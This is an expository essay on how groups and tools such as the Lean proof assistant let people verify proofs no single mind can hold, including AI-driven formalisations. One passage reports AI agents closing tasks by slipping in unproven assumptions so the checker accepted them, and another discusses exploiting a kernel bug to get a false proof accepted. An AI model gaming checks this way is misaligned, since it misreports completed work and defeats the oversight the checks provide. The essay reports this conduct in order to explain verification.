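# How engineers and scientists understand systems too large for one mind, and what this means for understanding AI models

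## What one person can hold in mind, and how groups know more

Engineers and scientists regularly work with systems that no single person fully understands. A modern processor, the Linux operating system's kernel, a 15,000-page mathematical proof and the genome of a living cell all have more parts than one person could think about together, and often more than one person could learn in a lifetime. Groups of people still check, repair and deliberately change such systems. Collective understanding is the ability of a group, with its tools and written records, to explain, predict, repair or change a system that no member could handle alone. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text, have made the subject more important because nobody designed their inner workings part by part and researchers disagree about whether anyone can understand them.

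### Working memory

Working memory is the small store a person uses to hold and manipulate information in the moment, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, define it as the ability to keep a little information highly accessible for a short time. Long-term memory, which holds knowledge such as a language or a trade, has no comparable limit.

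Short-term memory is limited by the number of items it holds, almost regardless of how much information each one carries. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compares memory for binary digits, which carry one bit each, decimal digits, which carry about 3.3, and words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they could also repeat about 23 binary digits, but only two or three words. In the experiments they managed about nine binary digits and about five words. Miller called each item a chunk, meaning a group that memory treats as one unit because the person has learned it as a pattern.

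A person can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. For example, the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are far too many to repeat after one hearing if each digit is remembered separately. But they can be split into 101, 000, 100, 111, 001 and 110, and someone who has learned to call these groups 5, 0, 4, 7, 1 and 6 has six things to remember. Sidney Smith, whose experiment Miller described, gave 20 people five or ten minutes to study codes like this. Their spans grew, but by less than the group sizes would predict, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake.

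Miller suspected that the recurring number seven was a coincidence. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued for about four chunks, with averages between three and five. People rehearse silently and form new chunks as they listen, so counting the items they recall overstates how many separate chunks they hold in memory. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" look like twelve items, but a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four to remember. Cowan therefore gathered experiments that made regrouping and rehearsal difficult, for instance by flashing more items than anyone could group in time, or by having people keep repeating a single word aloud.

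Psychologists still disagree about the details of working memory's limits. In experiments by Chen and Cowan, people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026). Other psychologists doubt that memory has separate slots. They think it divides one shared resource among all the items and holds each less precisely as more arrive. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) traces this disagreement back two decades. Whether the number is three or seven hardly matters for someone facing a system with millions of parts.

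### What expertise changes

Experts can cope with more than novices can, and chess helped psychologists study how. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game, then rebuilt it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. The master's advantage came from knowing many familiar arrangements of pieces, not from having a better memory in general.

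Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing the pauses between pieces. When players copied a board that stayed in view, they placed each piece from a single glance within about two seconds of the last, so a longer pause in the memory task probably marked the start of a new chunk. By this measure, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Most of the master's chunks were common formations, such as pawn chains or a castled king with its defenders.

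Chase and Simon had expected everyone to recall the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position, the amateur 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. Perhaps the master tied chunks together into some larger structure, or worked out where the remaining pieces would normally stand and guessed well. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, also pointed to flaws in the design: there were only three players, the master was out of practice, and a hand can pick up only four or five pieces at once. They tested 12 players, both on a physical board and on a computer screen, where hand size did not matter. On the screen, the masters' largest chunks averaged about 15 pieces. Players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks, though the masters and club players still recalled slightly more chunks than the novices. So expertise mainly makes chunks larger and increases their number only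 slightly, if at all.

Chunking works only when patterns recur and a person has had years to learn them. By a common estimate, a chess master knows about 50,000. When the pieces are placed at random, the master has no familiar patterns to recognise, and an engineer's experience should likewise help only to the extent that a system repeats itself. A well-trained memory also doesn't help with material that nobody has had time to read. Large systems exceed both what a person can hold in working memory at once and what a person can learn in a working life.

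### How knowledge outgrows one head

Writing and instruments are the oldest way around these limits. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) described how the crew of a US Navy ship, the Palau, navigated into port before satellite positioning. Every three minutes, a team of eight to ten worked out where the ship was. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks through an instrument with a compass scale and called out the bearings. A recorder wrote the numbers in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship had to be where the lines crossed. The plotter then checked the depth printed at that spot against the depth another sailor had just measured.

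Surveyors and instrument makers had done the trigonometry beforehand, so nobody in this chain had to. The plotter used their work by laying a protractor on a chart. Each sailor handled only a few numbers at a time, few enough to hold easily in working memory, and the crew recorded the rest in the log. Hutchins argued that the thinking that brings a ship into port is distributed across people and instruments, and that a psychologist who studied only individual minds would miss much of it. This idea is usually called distributed cognition.

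Members of a group also need to know who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in 1985 that couples share a "transactive memory", and later researchers extended the idea to work teams. Each member remembers some things in detail and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. Members pass new facts to whoever covers that field and take questions to the same person, if necessary through someone who knows whom to ask. Diane Liang and colleagues found that groups whose members had trained together remembered more of a task and made fewer errors than groups whose members had received the same training separately. The benefit seems to come from knowing who is good at what rather than from familiarity, because groups also did better when Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky gave members ratings of each other's skills without letting them talk beforehand. This shared memory is fragile,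 since the group loses any fact that only one member knows if that member leaves without writing it down.

Knowing whom to ask is of little use unless it is reasonable to believe the answer. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be. Suppose A has evidence for a statement and B has none, but B has good reasons to think A has done the necessary work. Then B's belief in the statement is rational, even if B could not follow A's evidence. B's reasons support the belief that A knows the subject but add nothing to the case for the statement itself, so every chain of such reliance must end with someone who has the evidence. B can check A's competence, but mostly by asking other experts, which means relying on them too. Hardwig allowed exceptions, such as when B has grounds to think A is biased or lying. When the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgment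 if possible.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy light produces particles that contain a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events, and found 47 that involved charm. The group that analysed about a third of the data spent about 60 person-years on it. The stages Bugg counted add up to 160 person-years, or about four working lives. Many of the authors would not know how the collaboration had arrived at a given number in the article. A few people wrote the draft, though none of them understood the whole, and the others met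 to argue over it and correct it.

### Interfaces, specifications and what "understanding" means

Groups make this reliance easier by writing down interfaces, which state how people may use one part of a system without knowing how it works inside. The plotter on the Palau needed a landmark's name and a number of degrees from the sailor at the rail, but did not need to know how the sight worked. An interface does for a group roughly what a chunk does for one person. Chase and Simon supposed that a player's short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to reach the contents in long-term memory. A newcomer can read an interface on the first day, whereas a chunk's label is useless to anyone who has not learned the pattern. But the user of an interface has to trust that the part works as described.

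To check that assumption, somebody needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system should do. What a check can establish also depends on which kind of understanding one wants, and there are at least four. When a car keeps stalling, a mechanic may be able to explain why it stalled this morning. The owner, who knows nothing about carburettors, may predict quite reliably that it will stall on the next cold day. Changing the car as intended is a separate skill, since one mechanic can diagnose the fault correctly and still botch the repair, and another can fix it by swapping parts without ever learning the cause. A passenger may have good grounds to trust the car, such as a recent inspection, without being able to explain, predict or fix its stalling. People who disagree about whether somebody understands a system often mean different kinds of understanding.

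The scope of the question matters as much. "Why did the car stall this morning?" is a local question, about one event or part. "These brakes never fail at any permitted load" is a global claim, about all behaviour. An investigator can settle a local question by tracing one chain of causes and ignoring nearly everything else in the system. Even many local answers may not settle a global claim, because the next case could be an exception. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take nearly 600 years. To be sure the circuit is correct, people need an argument that covers all inputs together, and a specification that defines what the argument must prove.

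Such an argument can itself be too long for one person. Hardwig's paper contains a small model of how a group may hold it:

- A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and also that *n* and *o* together imply *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Nobody here has the whole case for *p*. The example also describes an engineering project fairly well, if *m* and *n* are the claims that two components meet their specifications and *p* is the claim that the machine works. The work of C and D deserves as much scrutiny as that of A and B, because two sound components can still make a faulty machine if somebody has misjudged how they fit together.

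### Whether a group can understand

Hardwig saw two ways to say that someone knows *p*. Either D and E know it "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five knows it although no single member does. He thought readers might find the second easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it. Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, argues that there can be collective knowledge without a collective that knows it.

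A critic can accept all of this about knowledge and still deny that groups understand anything, because people can pass on knowledge, but not understanding, by telling each other things. Hardwig's own example supports the critic. When an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, he has every reason to believe it but no idea what it means. On this view, the 99 physicists have knowledge and well-placed trust, but only individuals understand anything, and each understands only a part.

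The best reply is that the group can check and correct its own work. If another laboratory doubts the published figure, the collaboration can trace it back to the 47 events, then to the rules for accepting them, and then to the photographs. It can find a mistake and work out what difference the mistake makes. No author could do that alone, but if one person could, everyone would call it understanding. The critic may reserve the word for individuals, but the group still has the ability that matters when a system needs repair.

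The critic is right, though, that a link between two fragments can go unnoticed if nobody knows both. Bugg remarked that the authors were all experimentalists, and that none of them could have made the revisions to theory that their result might require. Faulkner imagines a plotter on the Palau who is convinced that every depth measurement is wrong but follows the procedure anyway. The captain still gets the right position, but that stops being reassuring when something happens that the procedure does not cover. A group does not need a member who understands the whole, but it needs someone who understands each part and someone who understands each place where the parts meet. The system, or an explanation of it, must therefore divide into pieces small enough for one person to understand.

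Some researchers doubt that large AI models can be broken into parts in this way. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued against mechanistic interpretability (research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions) because he thinks no explanation a person could grasp would be faithful to the model. But people manage many other systems that no one person can hold in mind, so is human memory really the obstacle?

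## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: a proof its author could not hold in his head

Peter Scholze, a German mathematician and Fields medalist, spent much of 2019 struggling with a proof that he could not keep in his head. He and Dustin Clausen were developing new foundations for parts of geometry and analysis, and their hope of extending these to the real numbers depended on one theorem. They eventually wrote down an argument, but Scholze still had doubts about it. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, published on 5 December 2020, he asked for a computer check of the proof. Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and more than a dozen others completed the check on 14 July 2022.

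### The theorem and the doubt

Mathematicians usually describe limits and continuity with topological spaces, which are sets that come with a notion of which points lie close together. These spaces do not combine well with algebra. For example, the real numbers normally form a continuous line, but you can also make a copy in which every number is isolated from the others. Matching each number with itself passes the usual algebraic tests for whether the two copies are the same, even though they are different spaces. Clausen and Scholze proposed replacing topological spaces with "condensed sets", for which this matching fails the tests, as it should.

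Their theorem states that certain Ext groups are all zero. Roughly, the first Ext group of A and B lists the ways to build a larger object that contains B and looks like A once you ignore B. If the group is zero, the only way is to put A and B side by side. The higher Ext groups record more elaborate constructions of the same kind. In the theorem, A is a space of measures, which are ways of spreading weight over a set, and B is a space of vectors with an unusual rule for measuring length. The claim is global because it covers infinitely many choices of A and B.

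The proof centres on a statement of the form "for every … there is … for every … there is … for every … there is …". The object in each "there is" may depend on everything chosen before it, so choosing in the wrong order breaks the argument. Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved. He later wrote that he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'", and suspected that readers had the same problem. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, quote this remark and list the fields the proof draws on, from category theory to convex geometry. Few people have spent years learning the patterns of all these fields, so chunking helps less than it would in a proof from a single field.

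Scholze was about 99.9% sure of the theorem but did not think that was enough. Other mathematicians would use it without reading the proof, so a mistake might go unnoticed for years. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this proof. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some top mathematicians had also once accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake was found.

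Commelin was keen, but he worried that he would spend two years on the check and everyone would reply that they already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it, Quanta Magazine reported in *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021). So he asked Scholze to say publicly why the work mattered, and Scholze wrote the December post.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof on paper leaves out most of its steps because the author expects readers to fill them in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof, which leaves out no steps, as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand, so people write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks each step. Commelin and Topaz used Lean, which Leonardo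 de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013.

The user starts with definitions, either importing them from a library or writing new ones. For example, a definition of the factorial function might specify that the factorial of 0 is 1, and that the factorial of *n* + 1 is *n* + 1 times the factorial of *n*. The user then states a theorem about the defined objects and writes a proof. This short one, which uses that definition, comes from the home page of Lean, with the line breaks changed:

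```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first line names the theorem and states that for every natural number *n*, the factorial of *n* is greater than zero. The word "by" marks the start of the proof. The second line means "take any *n*". The third means "argue by induction on *n*, and prove each case with the tool called grind, using the definition of factorial". Induction produces two cases. For 0, the factorial is 1, which is positive. For *n* + 1, we may assume that the factorial of *n* is positive, and multiplying it by *n* + 1 gives another positive number.

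After each step, Lean displays what the user still has to prove and which facts are available, so nobody has to remember them. The display serves the same purpose as the bearing log on Hutchins's ship.

Commands such as "induction" and "grind" are tactics, small programs that construct a proof and write it in full in Lean's basic language. In that language, a proof is a kind of function. As *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) explains, a proof that every natural number is at least 0 is a function that takes any natural number and returns evidence that it is at least 0. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, then checks that each function in the full proof receives the kind of input it requires and returns what the statement specifies. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it should not get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever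 the tactic wrote.

Once the kernel accepts a theorem, other proofs can use it. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, collects such results, so someone who needs a standard inequality can cite it rather than prove it again. In September 2022, two months after the experiment ended, Brasca (2022), in *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, counted about 99,000 theorems and 41,000 definitions in the library. By August 2026 it had roughly tripled in size. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. In October, Hales gave the library's length as 2.5 million lines.

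The time needed to formalize Scholze's theorem depended largely on what Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained. In fewer than ten lines, Scholze's notes reduced the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects. The proof of that statement, about eight pages long, was the part he had worried about. Kevin Buzzard, who took part in the project, recalled in a Lean community chat (2025) that the eight pages took six months to formalize and the short reduction took more than a year. The reduction relied on theories that specialists take for granted but that nobody had yet written in Lean. Mathlib did not even have a definition of Ext groups when the project began.

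### The blueprint

The team divided the work using a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Commelin and Patrick Massot expanded Scholze's lecture notes into the *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023 version), which splits the argument into definitions and lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove the main one. Massot also wrote software that draws a graph of which definitions and lemmas depend on which others. To prove a lemma, a contributor needs the statements of the definitions and lemmas it depends on, but not their proofs.

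In Lean, a placeholder called "sorry" makes this possible. At one point the team needed to know that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, which means roughly that the standard tools of algebra work on them. Someone could state that claim with "sorry" in place of a proof, and everyone else could start using it the same day. Another contributor could then split it into six smaller claims, each with its own "sorry", for different people to prove. Commelin and Topaz call the outstanding claims mathematical debt. In a paper, this way of working would leave readers wondering whether the argument was circular, but Lean tracks every dependency and does not allow circular arguments.

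Each statement in the graph is an interface in the sense of the previous section, and Lean enforces it more strictly than a journal would. Mathematicians sometimes write that a fact follows "from the proof of" a lemma, so the reader has to go back through that proof. In Lean, other proofs can use only the lemma's statement, not anything inside its proof. This also helped when the team had to extend its definition of Ext from single objects to sequences of them. Proofs that relied only on the stated properties of Ext could stay as they were, and Lean flagged the ones that broke.

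Lean also does most of the checking that Hardwig's model requires when people combine each other's results. If a lemma applies only to positive numbers, nobody can use it until they have proved their number is positive. The contributors therefore did not have to trust each other's proofs, or each other's judgment about how the proofs fit together. According to Commelin and Topaz, someone working on one node did not need to remember, or even understand, the whole project.

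Later projects suggest that this did not depend on one unusually talented team. Rothgang describes a blueprint project for Carleson's theorem, a notoriously hard result about breaking functions into waves, in which many of the 28 contributors were undergraduates or specialists in other fields. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend proved parts of the prime number theorem in the same way. But somebody still has to design the graph, and in Scholze's experiment the blueprint began as his own notes. He gave mathematical support throughout, and he had been through every part of the proof even though he could not hold it all in mind at once.

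In *blogpost*, a chat thread that Commelin started in 2022, Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines in the finished formalisation, with 3,400 lemmas, 2,360 definitions and 136 theorems. The announcement named 16 people besides Commelin and Topaz who had worked on it.

### What Scholze learned

The team found only small errors, so the theorem stood. In a talk, Lean's developers (2026) said the contributors verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

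One simplification came from a gap in the library. The original argument used a construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution, and the proof that such resolutions exist relies on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalised. The team found that a more elementary construction, due to Saunders MacLane, had the two properties they needed. According to the Lean community's progress report, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, using it required a new lemma that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in print.

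Scholze also came to understand why his own proof worked. In his December post, he was puzzled that a theorem about the real numbers seemed to need a detour through series with whole-number coefficients, and he asked whether anyone could avoid it. Six months later, he wrote in a second blog post that he now saw what the detour was for. Formalising the proof had taken the team through a good deal of convex geometry, which made him realise that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. A shape is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With the ordinary rule for length, the points within distance 1 of the centre of a plane form a disc, which is convex. The rule in Scholze's theorem instead gives a four-pointed star with sides that curve inwards, and a line between two points in the star can pass outside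 it.

That explanation fits in one sentence, and a mathematician can keep it in mind while reading the rest. The kernel can confirm that a proof is correct without providing any such explanation. Scholze got his because people were writing out the details and discussing them with him, so in this case checking the proof happened to lead to understanding it. Mathematicians may miss that opportunity now that AI agents formalise large proofs in days.

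### What people still have to trust

A mathematician who accepts the theorem without reading the 91,000 lines is still trusting the proof checker, the definitions and the final statement.

Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can examine it, and anyone can write an independent one. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. Such comparisons take little time, since the fastest checker listed in the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* gets through the whole library in 63 seconds. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Another checker, nanoda, did not share the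 bug, but according to the release note (Lean 2026), Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. An honest mathematician is unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but the danger is greater when the author, human or AI, is trying to get a proof accepted by any means.

Definitions are harder to check, because the kernel cannot compare them with what people meant. Suppose someone had typed a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign in the definition of factorial. The factorial of 3 would be 7 instead of 6, but every value would still be positive, so the three-line theorem above would remain true and the kernel would accept its proof. Likewise, if the team had defined every Ext group to be zero, Scholze's theorem would hold automatically and the checked proof would be worthless. A subtler mistake in a definition could have the same effect by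 accident.

The final statement depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib, so reading them all is hardly practical. Mathlib's maintainers have experts review new definitions. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes a further check, a folder of tests written by Topaz and his colleagues. For the real numbers, they proved that Lean's version has a certain list of properties and that any two systems with those properties are essentially the same, so Lean's version must be the right one. For Ext, they proved, among other things, that a particular Ext group of two finite groups has the known, non-zero answer, which rules out the all-zero definition. Most of the tests are less conclusive than the one for the real numbers, and Commelin and Topaz compare them to the rule that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably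 a duck.

Even if every definition is right, the final statement may not be the theorem people think it is. Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. His version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Trying to prove the statement would quickly reveal this error, but not one that made the statement too easy, because the proof would succeed.

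Sometimes the code and the paper concern different theorems. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. A human expert in Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, but this takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. One recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

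Scholze's theorem is much easier to inspect. Its final statement is a few lines long, and Topaz wrote the tests so that mathematicians with little experience of Lean could roughly follow them. A sceptic can read the statement and the tests instead of the 91,000 lines, but then has to judge whether the formal definitions match the ideas mathematicians have in mind. Commelin and Topaz accept that no formal proof can establish this.

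## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof spread over 15,000 pages

Scholze had at least been through every part of his own proof, but probably nobody has done that for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote it in more than 500 articles over several decades. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, described it for general readers in a 1985 Scientific American article, *The Enormous Theorem*, and the title became the theorem's nickname. Thirty years later, Scientific American noted that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages.

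### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of transformations that you can combine and undo. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a cube, which looks the same after any of 24 rotations, because any of its six faces can be on top in any of four orientations. Doing two of these rotations in turn has the same effect as one of the 24, and each rotation has one that reverses it.

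Many groups break down into smaller ones. A regular hexagon has six rotations, counting the one that leaves it where it is. Each rotation is odd or even, according to how many places it moves the corners. Two odd or two even rotations combine to make an even one, and one of each makes an odd one, so the two labels form a group of two. The three even rotations form a group of three. The group of six therefore breaks into these two smaller groups, much as 6 is 2 × 3. A simple group does not break down, which is why mathematicians compare simple groups to prime numbers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the same simple groups can combine to form different larger groups. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle (three rotations and three reflections) also break into a group of two and a group of three, but they form a different group from the hexagon's rotations.

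According to the theorem, every finite simple group is one of these:

- a group of prime size, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, which contains the rearrangements of five or more objects that you can make with an even number of swaps
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems, such as arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours
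- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements

The classification covers every finite simple group, so mathematicians had to find the 26 sporadic groups and also prove that there were no others. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth nearly a century later, in 1965.

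Testa (2026) explained the basic strategy in lectures at Tsinghua University. Mathematicians suppose that some finite simple groups are missing from the list, and consider the smallest of them. Every smaller group inside it breaks down into simple groups that are on the list, so they already know a great deal about its parts. They then try to show that a group with such parts must be on the list after all.

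In 1954, Richard Brauer proposed that mathematicians could identify a finite simple group by studying the centraliser of an involution. An involution is a transformation that cancels itself when you do it twice, such as a half-turn. Its centraliser is the smaller group of transformations that can come before or after it with the same result. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every finite simple group has an even number of elements, apart from the groups of odd prime size. Any group with an even number of elements contains an involution, so their proof meant that mathematicians could try Brauer's strategy on all the remaining simple groups.

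### A hundred authors and one gap

Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for the classification in 1972. Mathematicians divided the work by the features an unknown group might have. A typical paper proved that any simple group with a certain feature must be one of a few known groups, and others could then use that result without repeating the proof. These theorems served as interfaces, like the lemmas in Commelin's blueprint, but no software checked that people used them correctly. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker therefore treat trust and consensus as part of the theorem's history.

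Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one case, the quasithin groups, depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Quasithin groups are, roughly, those too small for the general methods to handle. Mathematicians cited the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied the missing case in 2004, in 1,221 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that the original proof had omitted because of a miscalculation.

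By then there was also a danger that nobody would understand the proof once its experts died. Gorenstein had died in 1992 and many of the others were near retirement, while younger mathematicians had little reason to enter a field whose main problem was solved. The articles left out whatever seemed obvious to specialists at the time, and a reader fifty years later might be unable to fill it in. That reader also could not assume that the articles were correct. Aschbacher thought it impossible to write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes, as 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) recalls.

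Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had therefore started a second-generation proof, a series of books that would present the argument in one place with one set of definitions. They expected it to need only about 5,000 pages, partly because they knew the final list from the start, unlike the mathematicians who wrote the original proof. The first volume came out in 1994, and the series was still only partway through when Thomas (2015) wrote *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also published a 350-page overview, short enough for a newcomer to read in full.

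### The computer-checked proof

In a Lean community chat from about November 2024, one participant thought the classification was so long that getting people to formalise it would be hopeless, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Formalising Feit and Thompson's theorem alone had taken 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Between January and August 2026, Testa and colleagues at Tsinghua formalised that theorem and three others with an AI system called FormaTheoria. They produced 994,000 lines of Lean, whose longest chain of dependencies was 458 levels deep. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, still thought formalising the full classification was a very long way off. Less than two months later, on 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced that it had done so.

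The fullest account of how Axiom did it is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Axiom's staff started on 1 October by dividing the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Dozens of AI agents then took tasks from a shared list. Some broke theorems into lemmas or searched for existing results, while others wrote Lean code, reviewed statements or merged finished work. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could hand it to another agent as a new task.

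Agents often proved something other than what the project needed. In the early days they repeatedly finished a task by adding an assumption. 机器之心 compares this to showing that a heavy lorry can cross a bridge by assuming that the piers are strong enough. Lean accepts such proofs because the conclusion does follow from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

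By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster is simple, but three days later the team completed only one milestone task all day, even though dozens of agents were still writing code. Each remaining problem contained many smaller ones, and the amount of new code didn't indicate how much of the difficult part was left. Axiom made the tasks smaller and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the theorem it wanted.

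The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, about 17 times the length of Mathlib. About 1.2 million of those came from an earlier project, Qiuzhen-CFSG. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, counts 715 papers and books among the sources and maps which results depend on which.

As with Scholze's theorem, a sceptic still has to check the final statement, which is that every finite simple group has the same structure as one of the groups on a list written in Lean. If Axiom had left a group out, Lean should not accept any proof, but a list that includes too much could go unnoticed. Checking the list means reading the definitions of 18 families and 26 sporadic groups. When the proof came out, Axiom's repository listed its review status as a self-assessment. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple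 groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups and proves their sizes, so reviewers can compare its definitions of those groups with Axiom's.

### How serious the errors were

Most of the mistakes found in the published papers were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" that it had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages.

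One error was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups. A lemma stated that two quantities were always equal, but an agent found a group for which one of them was 1 when the equation required 2. Changing the equals sign to an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument had relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

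The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to identify a whole group from what they see near one of its involutions. Every finite group *G* has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written *O*(*G*). A normal subgroup is a part you can split off, like the three even rotations of the hexagon. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) calls *G* unbalanced if it has an involution with a centraliser *C* for which *O*(*C*) does not lie inside *O*(*G*). The theorem classifies unbalanced groups.

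In his proof, published in 1986, John Walter assumed that a certain operation on the groups in one family leads only to other groups in that family. The agents found a counterexample. The operation leads from the group PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7), which Walter's definition of the family excludes. The theorem was still true, but Walter's argument did not prove it. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and a theory Solomon had published in 1976 suggested another route. The agents then proved a new theorem, "preservation of simple tops", and combined it with known results to get the version they needed. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that used the original methods and did not need the new theorem.

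None of the 34 problems changed the list. Group theorists had been right about the theorem even though parts of its proof were wrong, much as Aschbacher expected. Their confidence probably never depended on every line being correct. They knew other ways to reach many of the results, and had used the classification for decades without running into a contradiction. That is good evidence that the list is correct, but it would not have led anyone to the mistake in Walter's paper.

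### Fermat's Last Theorem

Many more people have read the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem carefully. Andrew Wiles first presented the proof in 1993, but it contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the 129-page version Wiles published in 1995 took months to verify.

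The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also relies on a large body of earlier work, all of which a complete formal proof has to include. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had written a complete formal proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The formal proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

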